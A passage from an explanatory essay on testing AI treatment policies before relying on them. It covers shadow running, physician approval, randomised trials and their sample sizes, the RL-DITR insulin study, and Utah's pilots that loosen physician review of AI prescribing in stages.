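| Before testing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Passed the first test | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Passed both, independent tests | 144 | 48 | 75% |
| Passed both, overlapping tests | 144 | 96 | 60% |

If the second test only repeated the first, the chance would stay at 50 percent, so an overseer learns more from a mediocre test that works differently than from another version of a good test.

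In both cases, the sensible choice is to test the policy before deciding whether to adopt it. Suppose a trial would pass 90 percent of policies that reflect a real insight and 10 percent of those that don't. If the probability of insight is 75 percent before the trial, running it and adopting the policy only if it passes gains an average of 0.75 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.575 units. If the probability is 60 percent, the average gain is 0.38. Rejecting the policy outright gains nothing, so the trial is worthwhile as long as its expense and any harm to participants total less than this gain.

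The exact probabilities are not very reliable. Starting odds of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 4 would have put the policy exactly on the 80 percent threshold. The case for a trial depends much less on the starting odds than the case for adoption does, which is a good reason to prefer a trial when people disagree about those odds.

### From shadow running to a randomised trial

An overseer can begin a trial with almost no risk by running the policy in shadow mode, where nobody follows its recommendations, as the AI Clinician's developers planned to do in XP1. This can expose alarming advice, but it can't show whether patients would do better under the policy.

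In the next stage, the policy gives advice and a person approves or rejects it. This limits the harm, but it also limits what the overseer can learn. Doctors will accept most recommendations that resemble what they would have done anyway and reject many of the strange ones, so the disputed advice may hardly be tested. Good results at this stage are evidence for the policy and its supervisors together.

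A randomised comparison removes this problem by letting chance decide which patients the policy treats. The number of patients needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates under usual care and under the policy. The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5 percent significance level and 80 percent *power*, which means that the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 30 to 25 percent, n is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

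| Death rate under usual care | Death rate under the policy | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 120 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,250 |
| 30% | 28% | 8,100 |

A fairly small trial can test a claim of large benefit. The AI Clinician's estimated advantage implied at least a halving of the 16.4 percent death rate in its second database, and about 250 patients per group would usually be enough to detect a drop that large. Modest improvements are much harder to confirm. The three fluid trials enrolled between 1,000 and 1,563 patients each, so they could easily have missed a difference of two percentage points.

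A trial also loses power when the policy often agrees with the doctors. If the policy changes treatment for only half the patients and lowers their death rate from 30 to 25 percent, the overall rate falls only to 27.5 percent, and the trial needs about 5,100 patients per group. The overseer can avoid this by randomising only the patients for whom the policy and the doctors disagree. The trial then needs 1,250 per group again and tests only the disputed decisions. Doctors would have to be willing to let treatment be assigned at random in those cases, and they should refuse if the policy's advice looks plainly dangerous.

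### A learned insulin policy

A team in China has taken a learned treatment policy through several of these stages. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The team used the records of 12,981 patients to build a model of how blood glucose responds to insulin, and trained the policy against that model. They also trained it to imitate doctors so that its doses would stay within a reasonable range.

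Researchers first compared the policy's insulin doses with an expert panel's for 40 past patients. The policy differed from the panel by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. In a second hospital, experts who did not know which plan was which preferred the policy's plan to the treating doctor's about 64 percent of the time. Specialists then judged the policy's advice at the bedside for 20 current patients. These checks suit a policy meant to match good doctors, but they would have counted any dose better than the panel's as an error.

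Finally, 16 patients received five days of treatment guided by the policy, and doctors followed 90.2 percent of its recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L between the first and last days, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group, and glucose would probably have fallen under ordinary care too, since patients enter hospital to get it under control.

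A trial of 16 patients is also too small to rule out fairly common harms, let alone rare ones. If each patient has a probability q of a serious problem, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − q)ⁿ. A policy that caused severe low blood sugar in one patient in six would therefore have about a 5 percent chance of causing no cases among 16 patients. The trial showed that doctors were willing to use the program and that it caused no obvious disaster, which is a reasonable basis for the larger randomised trial the team recommends.

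### How Utah loosens physician review

Utah is using a similar progression for programs that prescribe drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which a program from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the program prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

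The pilot also limits what can go wrong. The program can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. A bad choice is usually easy to reverse, so the overseer can learn from mistakes that would be unacceptable in intensive care. The later reviews are still necessary because even if a hundred patients had no serious problems, the true rate could still be 3 percent.

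Another Utah pilot relaxes oversight in stages that depend on results. Legion, a company whose program renews psychiatric prescriptions, must show that physicians agree with more than 98 percent of its first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A program that disagreed with physicians in 5 percent of cases would almost certainly fail, even if it was right every time. That hardly matters for routine renewals, where the aim is to save time rather than discover better treatments. But an overseer who used the same rule for a sepsis policy would reject its insights along with its errors.

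An overseer learns more from examining the disagreements than from counting them. In a third pilot, the company Doctronic rated the risk in each case where its renewal program and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Slides from the State of Utah add that clinicians agreed with the program as often as they agreed with one another, so some of the disagreements may reflect differences between clinicians. Ratings of each disputed case by independent clinicians who did not know which decision was the program's would be more convincing than the company's own.

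Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal at that point, so the state could investigate the objections before giving the program more autonomy.
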